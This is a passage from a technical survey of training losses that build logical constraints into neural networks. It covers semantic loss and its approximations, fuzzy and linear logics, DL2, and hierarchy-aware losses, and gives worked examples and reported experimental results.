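Accuracy on single outputs fell because the semantic loss conflicts with the cross-entropy. In any correct sushi answer, 12 of the 16 outputs are false, so a network that always answered "false" would get 75% of them right without ever producing a ranking. The network trained on labels alone did barely better. Cross-entropy favors "false" outputs when the ranking is uncertain. If a kind of sushi has a 40% chance of being in first place, the best output under cross-entropy is 0.4, which rounds to "false". The semantic loss pushes the network to assign each kind a place. A wrong assignment produces two errors, one at the place chosen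 and one at the correct place, whereas answering "false" for every place produces only one.

Valid answers are still often wrong. When Ahmed, Teso and colleagues repeated the tests and added the entropy term restricted to satisfying assignments, 91.6% of the paths were valid but only 30.1% were correct. For the rankings, the figures were 96.0% and 18.2%.

Xu and colleagues chose simple networks and difficult constraints to make the effect visible, so these gains are probably larger than most users would see. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to find the minimum-weight route across 12-by-12 terrain maps from the computer game Warcraft II. Semantic loss raised the share of predicted routes that had minimum weight from 44.8% to 50.9%, and the share that were valid from 56.9% to 67.4%.

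### Faster circuits

Evaluating compiled circuits used to be a bottleneck even when they were small enough to store. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it can apply one operation to many numbers at once, but a circuit's connections are sparse and irregular, so most programs visited the gates one at a time. For the 4-by-4 grid circuit and a batch of 128 examples, *KLay* reports that an upward and downward pass done this way took 46 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and 108 milliseconds on a GPU.

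KLay sorts the gates into layers by their height above the inputs. It inserts a gate that passes the value on wherever a connection skips a layer, so that every layer depends only on the one below. It also merges duplicate parts. The GPU can then compute a whole layer at once by collecting the right values and adding or multiplying them in groups. This cut the time for the grid to 0.49 milliseconds. For a Warcraft circuit with 1.1 million gates, the time fell from about 11.5 seconds on an ordinary processor to 1.59 milliseconds on the GPU, less than the 2.80 milliseconds for the neural network itself.

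These timings leave out compilation, which KLay does not speed up, but they do mean that once a circuit exists, its size is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2018. In *DeepLog*, Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues (2026) have since built KLay into a software library that loads a constraint from a file and lets users add its semantic loss to ordinary training code in a few lines.

A GPU does not always make inference faster. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) reports that exact inference in its GPU system is slower than in ProbLog2, an established program for probabilistic logic. *REASON* (2026) describes a purpose-built accelerator that ran a set of reasoning tasks about 12 times as fast as a desktop GPU. *DPNL* (2026) changes the method instead, exploring assignments only as the calculation requires them and, where possible, avoiding building the complete formula first.

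### Constraints too large to compile

When the compiler runs out of time or memory, one can draw random assignments from the network's outputs and count how many satisfy the constraint, but this fails when valid answers are rare. If a network assigns equal probability to all nine digits in every Sudoku cell, only about one draw in 3 × 10⁵⁵ is a valid grid. Nearly every batch would contain no valid grid and so provide no information about how to adjust the network.

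Gradient estimates from sampling become more accurate as the network becomes more confident. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* reports a test in which a network learned to read handwritten digits from examples that gave only the sum of two four-digit numbers. The sampled gradients were useless at first but closely matched the exact ones after about 700 training steps, though the researchers had to train with exact gradients to get that far. The paper also proves that, for large constraints, nearly every output may have to be right before sampling becomes reliable.

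Semantic strengthening instead breaks the constraint into parts that are easy to compile, such as the rule for one row of a Sudoku. At first it multiplies the parts' probabilities as if they were independent. For the animal classifier, the four clauses have probabilities of 0.784, 0.86, 0.93 and 0.98. Their product is 0.615, while the exact probability of the constraint is 0.582. The error matters because related parts can conflict, as when the rule for a Sudoku row pushes a cell towards one digit and the rule for its column pushes the same cell towards another.

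Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck periodically pause training to measure the mutual information between parts that share variables. Mutual information is how much knowing whether one part holds reduces uncertainty about whether the other does, and it equals the error, in bits, from treating the two as independent. They compile the most dependent pairs into joint circuits, resume training, and repeat until they reach a limit on computation. In the animal example, the most dependent pair is "D or B or H" and "not D or not B". Their joint probability is 0.644, and multiplying it by 0.93 and 0.98 gives 0.587, already close to 0.582.

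They compared this with training on labels alone and with treating all the parts as independent throughout. On the Warcraft maps, the share of predicted routes with the lowest total weight was 44.8% with labels alone, 50.4% with independent parts and 61.2% with strengthening. For Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, the share solved was 16.8%, 22.1% and 28.0%. These experiments did not include the exact semantic loss, so they don't show how much the remaining approximation reduces accuracy. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues reported 50.9% for semantic loss on the Warcraft task, which is lower than the result for strengthening and suggests that details of training matter too.

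Tests on harder formulas were less encouraging. The hardness study compared approximate gradients with exact ones on 274 formulas from annual model-counting competitions. A gradient in the right direction was scored as 1 and an unrelated one as 0. Plain sampling with 10,000 draws scored at most 0.04 on average, while treating clauses as independent scored between 0.54 and 0.64. Semantic strengthening did not finish some formulas within the five-minute limit per gradient.

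The best method, at 0.72 to 0.82, was the new WeightME, which uses a logic solver to sample only satisfying assignments. It then compares how often each variable is true in these samples with the network's output for that variable. In the animal example, dog is true in 87% of the samples but the network's output for it is only 0.7, so the estimate pushes that output up.

Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt then adjusted the outputs directly to satisfy 33 of the easier formulas, which exact solvers can solve without difficulty. None of the fast approximations they tested succeeded consistently. Competition formulas may differ from the constraints engineers write, but the result is a reason to use exact compilation wherever possible.

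### Models that write one token at a time

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the outputs are not independent and multiplying them inside a circuit no longer gives the right answer. Even the probability that the tenth token is "dog" requires a sum over every possible sequence of nine tokens before it. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, note that this is #P-hard in general, however simple the constraint. They therefore compute the loss only in the neighbourhood of a text that the model has written:

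1. The model writes a sample text.
2. For each position, the algorithm tries every possible token while keeping the rest of the text fixed, and the model gives the probability of each resulting text.
3. Dividing these probabilities by their total for that position gives the probability of each token there, given all the others.
4. The algorithm treats the positions as independent, enters these probabilities into the constraint's circuit, and takes the negative logarithm of the result.

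Suppose the sample is "the cat sat", with probability 0.03, and the only alternative for the second word is "dog", where "the dog sat" has probability 0.01. The second position then has probability 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog". If the constraint forbids "dog", the loss penalises that 0.25 even though the sample contains no forbidden word. Texts very unlike the sample have little influence on the loss until the model samples something similar to them.

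Ahmed and colleagues used this loss to make GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, less toxic. The constraint prohibited a list of swear words and slurs. They added the loss to SGEAT, an existing method that trains the model further on the less toxic part of its own output. The test used almost 100,000 prompts with 25 continuations each, and Perspective API, an automated service, scored the toxicity. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 34.11% of prompts. SGEAT reduced this to 14.05%, and adding the loss reduced it to 9.80%. For toxic prompts, the figures were 67.27%, 35.72% and 20.07%.

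Adding the loss did not make the model less fluent than SGEAT alone did. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was 25.85 for the original model, 28.72 after SGEAT and 28.14 with the loss added. Training with the loss evidently also discouraged some toxic text that contained none of the listed words. Blocking those words during generation by the original model still left toxic continuations for 27.92% of prompts, and combining that block with SGEAT left 10.73%, slightly more than training with the loss. The toxicity figures all come from one automated scorer.

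### Informativeness and the size of the gradient

A strict constraint rules out more answers than a loose one, so it might seem to offer a stronger training signal. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, examine this idea by defining a constraint's informativeness as

I = −log₂(satisfying assignments / all assignments)

"At least one animal" allows seven of the eight assignments, which gives 0.19 bits. "Exactly one animal" allows three and gives 1.4 bits, and a full label allows one and gives 3 bits. The sushi constraint gives 11.4 bits.

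If W is the weighted model count, the gradient of the semantic loss is the gradient of W multiplied by −1/W. Richardson and colleagues write 1/W as A × 2ᴵ, where A is the probability of satisfying the constraint with every output at 0.5, divided by W. If W is at least as large as that probability, A is at most 1, so the loss magnifies the gradient of W by at most 2ᴵ. For the animal classifier, 2ᴵ is 2.67 and A is 0.375/0.582 = 0.64, so the gradient is magnified by 1.72.

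The gradient of W tends to be smaller for strict constraints, so a larger factor does not necessarily produce a larger training step. For example, with a full label for n variables and every output at 0.5, the factor is 2ⁿ, but each slope of W has size 2/2ⁿ, so each slope of the loss has size 2 regardless of n. Richardson and colleagues caution that informative constraints do not always produce larger or better updates, but they did not train any models to test the idea.

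They use the result to suggest why ordinary language-model training works so well. Its cross-entropy loss is the semantic loss of a constraint that requires every token to match the training text. Only one assignment satisfies that constraint, so no other satisfiable constraint on the same variables is more informative. Replacing it with looser logical rules may therefore weaken the training signal, and they propose using such rules mainly to identify which examples are worth learning from.

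## Translating constraints with fuzzy logic

Semantic loss becomes slow to compute for large constraints because it adds up the probabilities of all satisfying assignments. Fuzzy logic avoids that sum by treating each output as a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true) and replacing "and", "or" and "implies" with arithmetic. A program can then compute the truth value of the whole constraint directly from its formula. The training loss is usually 1 minus that value.

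### Three sets of operations

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compare many such operations, of which three sets are the most common. If A has truth value a and B has truth value b, then "not A" is 1 − a in all three, and the rest are:

| | A and B | A or B | A implies B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) |
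| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + b, 1) |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ab |

All of these agree with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1. The last column treats "A implies B" as "not A or B". A second kind of implication equals 1 whenever a ≤ b. Otherwise, it equals b in Gödel logic and b/a in product logic, where it is called the Goguen implication. In Łukasiewicz logic, the two kinds are the same.

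Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a network that describes two objects in a picture. The rule is that if x is a chair and y is part of x, then y is a cushion or an armrest. The network gives 0.9 to the first object being a chair and 0.95 to the second being part of it. For the second object, it gives 0.5 to "cushion" and 0.1 to "armrest". In product logic, the "if" part is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the "then" part is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the rule has truth value 1 − 0.855 + 0.855 × 0.55 = 0.615. The table shows this value under all three logics, with its slope for each output:

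| | Truth value | Cushion | Armrest | Chair | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Product | 0.615 | 0.77 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.41 |

Training raises the outputs with positive slopes and lowers those with negative ones. Gödel logic changes only the "cushion" output, while Łukasiewicz logic changes all four outputs equally strongly. Product logic mainly raises "cushion", which is the sensible correction. It also lowers the network's confidence that the first object is a chair, because an implication holds whenever its "if" part is false.

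### Equivalent sentences with different values

Rewriting a sentence can change its fuzzy truth value even if the meaning stays the same. If A has the value 0.5, product logic gives "A and A" the value 0.25. Gödel logic gives "A or not A" the value 0.5, although it is always true. Łukasiewicz logic correctly gives it the value 1, but gives "A and A" the value 0. Semantic loss doesn't have this problem, since equivalent constraints always have equal losses.

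The effect is large even for the three-animal classifier. With outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the exactly-one constraint has these values when written as four clauses and as a list of the three permitted cases:

| | Four clauses | Three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.615 | 0.542 |
| Exact probability | 0.582 | 0.582 |

Under Łukasiewicz logic, every clause has the value 1 whenever the outputs add up to 1, as softmax outputs always do. The loss is then zero whatever the network predicts, so the constraint has no effect on training.

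Product logic gives the exact probability when no variable occurs twice in the sentence, as in the chair example. Here variables repeat, and for the four clauses product logic gives the same estimate that semantic strengthening starts from. For the three cases, the product "or" subtracts an overlap even though the cases are mutually exclusive.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (*Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, 2024) measured how well fuzzy logics preserve truth. They averaged the fuzzy value of each of 22 sentences over all possible inputs, choosing sentences that are always true in ordinary logic, whatever the values of their variables. A logic that preserved truth perfectly would score 1. Łukasiewicz logic averaged 0.93, product logic 0.79, and the Gödel operations in the first table 0.75. The ranking depends partly on the choice of sentences.

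Fuzzy logic is less accurate, but it does not require compiling the constraint. The computation grows with the length of the logical sentence, regardless of how many satisfying assignments it has. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) found no significant slowdown from adding such losses to image classifiers, though it expected one for constraints that require running the network a second time. When a constraint is too large to compile, an approximate loss like this may be the only practical choice.

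### Rules about objects and numbers

Fuzzy methods can also handle rules that are awkward or impossible to write with a fixed list of true-or-false variables, such as the chair rule, which applies to every pair of objects. They usually compute the quantifier "for every" as a long "and" over the objects in the data, and the quantifier "there is" as a long "or".

Semantic-based regularisation, which Diligenti, Gori and Saccà described in 2017, uses rules of this kind along with labelled and unlabelled examples. A learned function gives the truth value of each property, such as "is a chair". The method computes how true each rule is over the examples and adds a penalty if the rule is less than fully true.

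Logic Tensor Networks, introduced by Serafini and d'Avila Garcez in 2016, represent every object as a list of numbers and every property or relation as a trainable function of those numbers. Their rules can name particular objects and use functions such as "the owner of x". Training adjusts the functions to make the rules as true as possible overall.

Semantic loss could handle a quantified rule over a fixed set of objects if the rule were written out once for each combination of objects. For 100 objects, though, the chair rule has 10,000 copies that share many variables, and a single circuit would have to cover them all. A fuzzy method can instead estimate the rule's truth value from a small batch of objects at each training step. Van Krieken and colleagues note that this estimate varies from batch to batch.

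Fuzzy operations also apply to rules about time and obligation. Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, use Łukasiewicz operations for rules such as "whenever the light is red, do not move". They compute truth values across several "worlds", which can represent moments in time or what different agents believe.

DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, allows constraints that compare numbers. Its losses range from 0, meaning true, to infinity. The loss for x ≤ y is max(x − y, 0), "and" adds losses, and "or" multiplies them. One of the constraints Flinkow and colleagues tested requires a traffic-sign classifier to give danger signs a total probability of either at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. A total of 0.7 misses the first limit by 0.68 and the second by 0.28, so the loss is 0.68 × 0.28 ≈ 0.19. Semantic loss can't express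 this constraint because the variables in its constraints can only be true or false.

DL2 has no operation for "not", so a program must first turn "not (x ≤ y)" into "y < x". The loss also depends on the scale of the numbers. It is 1 for 21 ≤ 20 but 1,000 for 21,000 ≤ 20,000. Flinkow and colleagues avoid this in their fuzzy comparison by dividing the difference by |x| + |y|.

A DL2 constraint can also cover every slightly altered version of a training image. There are too many versions to check, so the program searches for one with a high loss by following the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then trains the network on that image.

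### Problems with gradients

Van Krieken and colleagues found many standard fuzzy operations unsuitable for training, especially in rules that apply to every object. Gödel logic gives such a rule the lowest truth value among the objects, so only the object with that value affects training. Suppose the rule is "all ravens are black" and one raven is covered in red paint. If the network correctly recognises it as a red raven, the whole correction goes to that raven.

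Łukasiewicz logic has the opposite problem. For n objects, its "and" has a nonzero gradient only if the average truth value is above (n − 1)/n. With ten objects, the average must exceed 0.9, and only one in 3.6 million combinations of truth values meets that condition.

In product logic, the slope for each object is the product of all the other truth values, so a badly violated rule produces almost no correction. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the slope for a truth value x becomes 1/x. The result resembles cross-entropy with "true" as every label. However, 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0. *sLTN* (2026), a paper on a version of Logic Tensor Networks, describes how such slopes can make training unstable unless the program keeps truth values away from 0 and 1.

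With implications, it also matters whether training raises the truth value of the "then" part or lowers that of the "if" part. In tests on MNIST, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) found that many of the useful corrections lowered the "if" part. This makes sense for a rule like "ravens are black", since most objects that aren't black aren't ravens either. The second kind of Gödel implication can't make that correction because its gradient with respect to the "if" part is zero. Training with either this implication or the Goguen implication did worse than training on the labels alone.

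Van Krieken and colleagues got their best results from a reshaped version of the product implication. More generally, their largest gains came from mixed sets of operations that no longer obey the usual laws of logic, so a more faithful translation of the constraint isn't necessarily better for training.

### Comparing the logics in training

Flinkow and colleagues trained image classifiers with DL2 and several fuzzy logics, using the search for altered images described above. They measured ordinary accuracy and "constraint security", the share of test images for which a similar search finds no violation. For traffic signs, they applied the rule about total probabilities to six groups of signs. Constraint security rose from 63.6% to 88.6% with DL2 and to 92.8–94.2% with the fuzzy logics, while accuracy stayed at about 98%.

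Implications caused far more trouble. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the constraint contained rules such as "if the cat output is at least 0.1, the dog output must be at least the frog output". A network can satisfy this rule by never giving "cat" a probability of 0.1, even for pictures of cats, and several networks did much the same for most classes:

| Training | Accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|
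| No constraint | 62.8% | 37.0% |
| DL2 | 65.5% | 61.7% |
| Gödel | 58.9% | 86.1% |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.7% | 97.1% |
| Product | 13.1% | 13.3% |

The Gödel row uses the implication with no slope for the "if" part, which may be why accuracy held up. Lowering the "if" part is the right correction for most pictures, since most of them don't show a cat, but it is wrong for those that do. The implication alone can't distinguish these cases. The ordinary loss can, because it uses the labels, but here it wasn't strong enough to prevent the damage.

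The same study tested whether theoretical properties of a logic predict its performance. One is shadow-lifting, which requires "A and B" to become truer whenever either part does. Gödel logic lacks this property, because if A is 0.1, raising B from 0.2 to 0.9 leaves "A and B" at 0.1. Product logic has it but did slightly worse than the other fuzzy logics on traffic signs. Flinkow and colleagues concluded that strong slopes matter more than these properties, and that no logic is best for every task.

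### Semantic objective functions

Mendez-Lucero and colleagues try to fix a flaw in semantic loss itself. It has many minima, and they suspect that these ruin accuracy at large weights.

Their semantic objective functions instead have a single minimum, where all satisfying assignments are equally likely. One version uses the Fisher–Rao distance between probability distributions. If there are N satisfying assignments and the network gives assignment s the probability f(s), the loss is

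arccos( Σ √(f(s)/N) )

where the sum covers the satisfying assignments. Another version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

With the MNIST training labels and the exactly-one constraint, the Fisher–Rao version reached 98.44% accuracy and semantic loss reached 97.78%. The new losses were also much less sensitive to their weight, and MNIST accuracy never fell below 94%. On Fashion-MNIST, Fisher–Rao reached 88.23% and semantic loss 87.81%, a difference within the margin of error.

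A target that makes every permitted answer equally likely is odd for a picture of a single animal. For outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the Fisher–Rao loss is 0.88. It rises to 0.96 if the network is certain of "dog" and falls to 0.84 if all three outputs are one third. The loss therefore favours uncertain predictions, unlike semantic loss, which favours confident ones. This may help prevent overconfidence when every picture has a label, but it doesn't move predictions for unlabelled pictures towards a particular class. The method also assumes that all satisfying assignments are available, so large constraints still require heavy computation.

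### Quantitative linear logic

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different defect of fuzzy and DL2 losses, that most of their values have no clear logical meaning. Fischer and colleagues proved that a DL2 loss of exactly 0 means the network satisfies the constraint, but training rarely reaches that value. The theorem doesn't establish what a loss of 0.1 means or why reducing it should help.

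The new logic builds on linear logic, which treats statements as resources that a proof can't freely copy or discard. Losses run from minus infinity (completely true) to plus infinity (completely false). If A and B have losses a and b, then:

- "not A" has loss −a
- "A implies B" has loss b − a
- "A and B" has loss (1/p) · ln(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)
- "A or B" has loss −(1/p) · ln(e⁻ᵖᵃ + e⁻ᵖᵇ)

The parameter p controls how closely "and" approximates the maximum of the two losses and "or" the minimum. Both parts always receive a nonzero gradient, and in an "and" the more badly violated part receives the larger one.

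Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no "and" operation on numbers can have three desirable properties at once: responding smoothly to both parts, giving the same result however the parts are grouped, and making "A and A" equal to A. Quantitative linear logic gives up the third, so the loss for "A and A" exceeds the loss for A by (ln 2)/p, or about 0.14 when p is 5. The way a constraint is written therefore still affects the loss, but less as p increases.

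For constraints without quantifiers, Capucci and colleagues prove that e^(−loss) equals a degree of provability, the best score that any proof of the constraint can achieve from the network's outputs. This gives every loss a logical meaning, but provability isn't the same as ordinary truth. For example, if A and B each have a loss of 0.1, both are slightly false, but with p = 5 the loss for "A or B" is −0.04, which is on the true side of zero.

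Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, tested the logic in training. They used Marabou, a program that can prove that a constraint holds for every permitted change to an image. One MNIST test required the correct digit to keep the highest raw score when each pixel changed by up to 0.2. Marabou proved this for 46.0% of the test images it checked after training with the new logic, and for 10.4% after training with DL2. It proved this for none of the images after training with any of the four fuzzy logics, even though the search for violations had found none for 92% to 95% of images.

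This is likely because the search follows the gradient of the same fuzzy loss used in training. Once the constraint holds for an image, that gradient can vanish, so the search stalls even if a violation is nearby. High constraint security may therefore reflect a weak search, so the scores in the 2024 comparison also warrant caution.

The advantage of the new logic varied between tasks. In the task using pictures of dice, the network must not predict two opposite faces at once. Marabou proved that networks trained with the new logic met this constraint for 14.7% of images, compared with 6.2% for ordinary training, but results varied widely between runs. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as demonstrations on small networks, and they have not proved a bound linking a low training loss to ordinary satisfaction of the constraint. Neither their study nor the 2024 comparison included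 semantic loss, so the results don't show whether its exact probability would have trained the networks better.

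## Losses built from class hierarchies and the cost of confusions

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so training with it does not favour mild mistakes over dangerous ones. If a traffic-sign classifier mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign, a car relying on it will still slow down and give way, but if it mistakes the stop sign for a speed limit sign, the car may drive straight through the junction.

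In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) give the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree is far worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. They also compared well-known image classifiers from several years and found that the newer ones made far fewer mistakes, but that these were about as severe as those of the older classifiers.

A class hierarchy records which classes are subclasses of others, and this is some of the missing information. Engineers can turn the hierarchy into logical rules about the outputs, or into distances between classes that determine how heavily the loss penalises each confusion.

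### A hierarchy as a set of rules

Each link in a hierarchy becomes an implication, such as "dog implies animal". The network needs a separate sigmoid output for each class, because a picture of a dog should be labelled both "dog" and "animal". Suppose the outputs are 0.8 for dog and 0.6 for animal. The rule fails only if "dog" is true and "animal" is false, which has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The rule holds with probability 0.68, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.68, or about 0.39.

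The slope of the loss is −0.8/0.68 = −1.18 for "animal" and 0.4/0.68 = 0.59 for "dog". A gradient descent step therefore raises "animal" and lowers "dog", and the slope is twice as steep for "animal". This step is mostly right for a picture of a dog. For a picture of a sofa, both outputs should fall, but only a label can provide that information.

Implications alone would allow a picture to be labeled both a dog and a cat. In 2014, Deng and colleagues introduced hierarchy and exclusion (HEX) graphs, in which an arrow joins a class to its subclass and a plain line joins two mutually exclusive classes. *Structured Output Learning with Abstention* (2018) defines an assignment as legal if no subclass is true while its parent is false and no two mutually exclusive classes are both true. Classes without a link between them may overlap.

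Take a graph in which a husky is a kind of dog, and dogs and cats exclude each other. Four of the eight assignments are legal. With outputs of 0.8 for dog, 0.5 for husky and 0.3 for cat, independent sampling gives them these probabilities:

- none of the three: 0.07
- dog, but not husky: 0.28
- dog and husky: 0.28
- cat: 0.03

The probabilities of the legal assignments add up to 0.66, and training with semantic loss would push that total towards 1. The HEX model instead divides each of these probabilities by their total and gives illegal assignments probability zero from the start. The probability of "dog" is then 0.56/0.66, or 0.85. If the picture's only label is "dog", training can raise this probability without specifying the breed.

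That ability was the model's main attraction. According to *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models* (2015), the model achieved the best results of its time on photographs whose labels came from different levels of a hierarchy. It also needed specialised algorithms to compute the total.

### Coherent multi-label networks

Hierarchies without exclusions allow a much cheaper guarantee. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, add a final layer that replaces the output for each class A with

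MCM(A) = max h(B), over A itself and all its subclasses B

where h(B) is the network's original output for B. With 0.8 for dog and 0.6 for animal, the layer raises "animal" to 0.8. A parent's output can never be lower than its subclass's, so the predictions obey the hierarchy whatever threshold the engineer uses to turn outputs into labels. This requires no circuit and no sum over assignments.

Ordinary cross-entropy works badly with this layer. Suppose the picture shows a cat, and the original outputs are 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for animal. The layer sets "animal" to 0.3, the value of the dog output. Since "animal" is true, training tries to increase this value, and does so by raising "dog". The slope of the loss with respect to the dog output is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3 = −1.9, when it should be positive, and the slope with respect to the original animal output is zero.

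Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz fix this with the max constraint loss. Let y be 1 for a true label and 0 for a false one. The loss for class A is

−y(A) · ln max[y(B) · h(B)] − (1 − y(A)) · ln(1 − MCM(A))

where the first maximum again covers A and its subclasses. Multiplying by y(B) removes false subclasses from that maximum, so a wrong "dog" can no longer take credit for a right "animal". In the cat example, the slopes become 1.4 for dog and −10 for animal, both with the right sign. The correction matters more in deep hierarchies. If a wrong class has ten true ancestors, all with lower outputs, ordinary cross-entropy lowers the wrong output only if it is already above 10/11.

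The researchers tested the method on 20 standard datasets, 16 of them about the functions of genes. They scored each system by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Their network had the best score on 17 datasets. Its lead was usually small, and on one gene dataset it scored 0.255 against 0.252 for the runner-up, but on images of microalgae it scored 0.758 against 0.530.

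They also separated the contributions of the layer and the loss on eight of the gene datasets. Correcting an ordinary network's outputs after training gave an average score of 0.225. Training with the layer and ordinary cross-entropy gave 0.237, and adding the new loss gave 0.241, so the layer accounts for most of the gain. *GHiML* (2026), which classifies seabed images, still uses the method and describes it as a robust standard.

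### Ontologies compiled into circuits

An ontology can hold richer rules than a hierarchy, including rules about relations between things. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) gives an example from music, in which no artist is a record label and only artists can influence one another. A program that extracts "Dischord Records influenced The Smiths" from a badly parsed sentence has made a mistake, because Dischord Records is a label.

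Description logic is a family of formal languages for writing such rules. Lazzari and colleagues translate the rules into a formula about two things and the relations between them, compile the formula into a circuit, and use the circuit in training. They cite Xu and colleagues' loss, but the formula they print is the weighted model count without the negative logarithm.

The researchers created artificial data from a randomly generated ontology with ten mutually exclusive types, five relations, and rules about which types each relation can connect. They drew 100 individuals and their relations from the circuit and turned each pair of individuals into a list of numbers with random noise. They trained a small network on 1,000 examples to use these numbers to recover the types of both individuals and every relation between them. They tested it on 500 other examples, using four kinds of noise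 and three runs for each.

One baseline was the same network without constraints. Another was DeepProbLog, which combines neural networks with a probabilistic logic program. The researchers also tried a semantic probabilistic layer, which builds the constraint into the network's output and which the next section describes. Averaged over the four kinds of noise, with the largest of three weights for the semantic loss, the results were:

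| Method | Obeys the ontology | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| DeepProbLog | 99.9% | 3.1% |
| Semantic loss | 99.4% | 16.2% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 31.7% |

The semantic loss made nearly every answer consistent with the ontology but did not increase the number of correct answers. In a second test, the researchers supplied the correct types, so the network had to predict only the relations. Without the semantic loss, the network obeyed the ontology in 69% to 89% of cases, and adding the loss changed those figures by less than one percentage point.

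None of the test ontologies contained a subclass relation, because random subclass rules can contradict random exclusions. The experiment therefore tested exclusions and relations more than hierarchies. The number of clauses grew exponentially with the size of the ontology, which limits the method to fairly small ontologies.

### Distances between classes

Bertinetto and colleagues still use a softmax to choose a single class, but they change how the loss treats the wrong classes. For example, stop and yield signs belong to a group of right-of-way signs, while speed limit signs are outside that group.

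Their *hierarchical cross-entropy* breaks the choice of a class into steps down the tree. Let N₀ be the root, N₁ the next node on the way to the correct class, and so on down to the correct class itself. The loss is

−Σ e^(−αk) · ln p(Nₖ | Nₖ₋₁)

where k counts the steps from the root. Each conditional probability comes from adding up softmax outputs. For a stop sign, p(N₁ | N₀) is the total for stop and yield, and p(N₂ | N₁) is stop's share of that total. With α = 0, the steps multiply back together and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. A larger α reduces the weight of the later steps, so confusing two right-of-way signs costs less relative to leaving the group.

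*Soft labels* change the target instead. An ordinary target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. A soft label gives class A the share

e^(−β · d(A, C)) / Σ e^(−β · d(B, C))

where C is the correct class and the sum covers all classes B. The distance d is the height of the smallest group that contains both classes, divided by the height of the whole tree. From stop, the distances are 0 to itself, 0.5 to yield and 1 to speed limit. With β = 4, the target for a stop sign is 0.867 for stop, 0.117 for yield and 0.016 for speed limit. The loss is the usual cross-entropy against this target.

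Both losses separate two predictions that ordinary cross-entropy scores equally:

| Stop | Yield | Speed limit | Cross-entropy | Hierarchical, α = 0.5 | Soft labels, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

### Fewer mistakes or milder ones

Bertinetto and colleagues measure the severity of a mistake as the height of the smallest group that contains both the correct class and the chosen one. Mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign has a severity of 1, and mistaking it for a speed limit sign has a severity of 2. They average severity over the misclassified images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the class with the highest output is correct.

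They trained the same network with each loss on two photograph collections: tieredImageNet-H, with 608 classes of objects and animals in a tree of height 13, and iNaturalist 2019, with 1,010 species in a biological classification. The mild setting was α = 0.2 or 0.1 for hierarchical cross-entropy and β = 30 for soft labels. The strong setting was α = 0.5 and β = 5 or 10.

| Loss | tieredImageNet-H accuracy | Severity | iNaturalist accuracy | Severity |
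|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.4% | 6.97 | 56.0% | 2.43 |
| Hierarchical, mild | 67.7% | 6.87 | 56.0% | 2.33 |
| Hierarchical, strong | 62.8% | 6.58 | 47.9% | 2.16 |
| Soft labels, mild | 68.3% | 6.98 | 56.0% | 2.35 |
| Soft labels, strong | 62.7% | 6.62 | 44.5% | 2.10 |

On iNaturalist, the mild settings reduced severity slightly without lowering accuracy. Settings that reduced severity more lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points there, and by nearly 6 on tieredImageNet-H.

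Averaging severity over mistakes alone makes the strong settings look better than they are, because the average falls when a classifier adds many mild mistakes. If correct answers count as zero, the average severity over all iNaturalist images was 1.07 for cross-entropy and 1.03 for mild hierarchical cross-entropy. The strong settings were worse than cross-entropy by this measure, at 1.13 and 1.16.

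The number of classes may partly explain the results with soft labels. With β = 4, each distant class receives a weight of 0.018, compared with 1 for the correct class. But if the example had 1,000 speed limits instead of one, together they would receive most of the target probability, leaving "stop" with about 5%.

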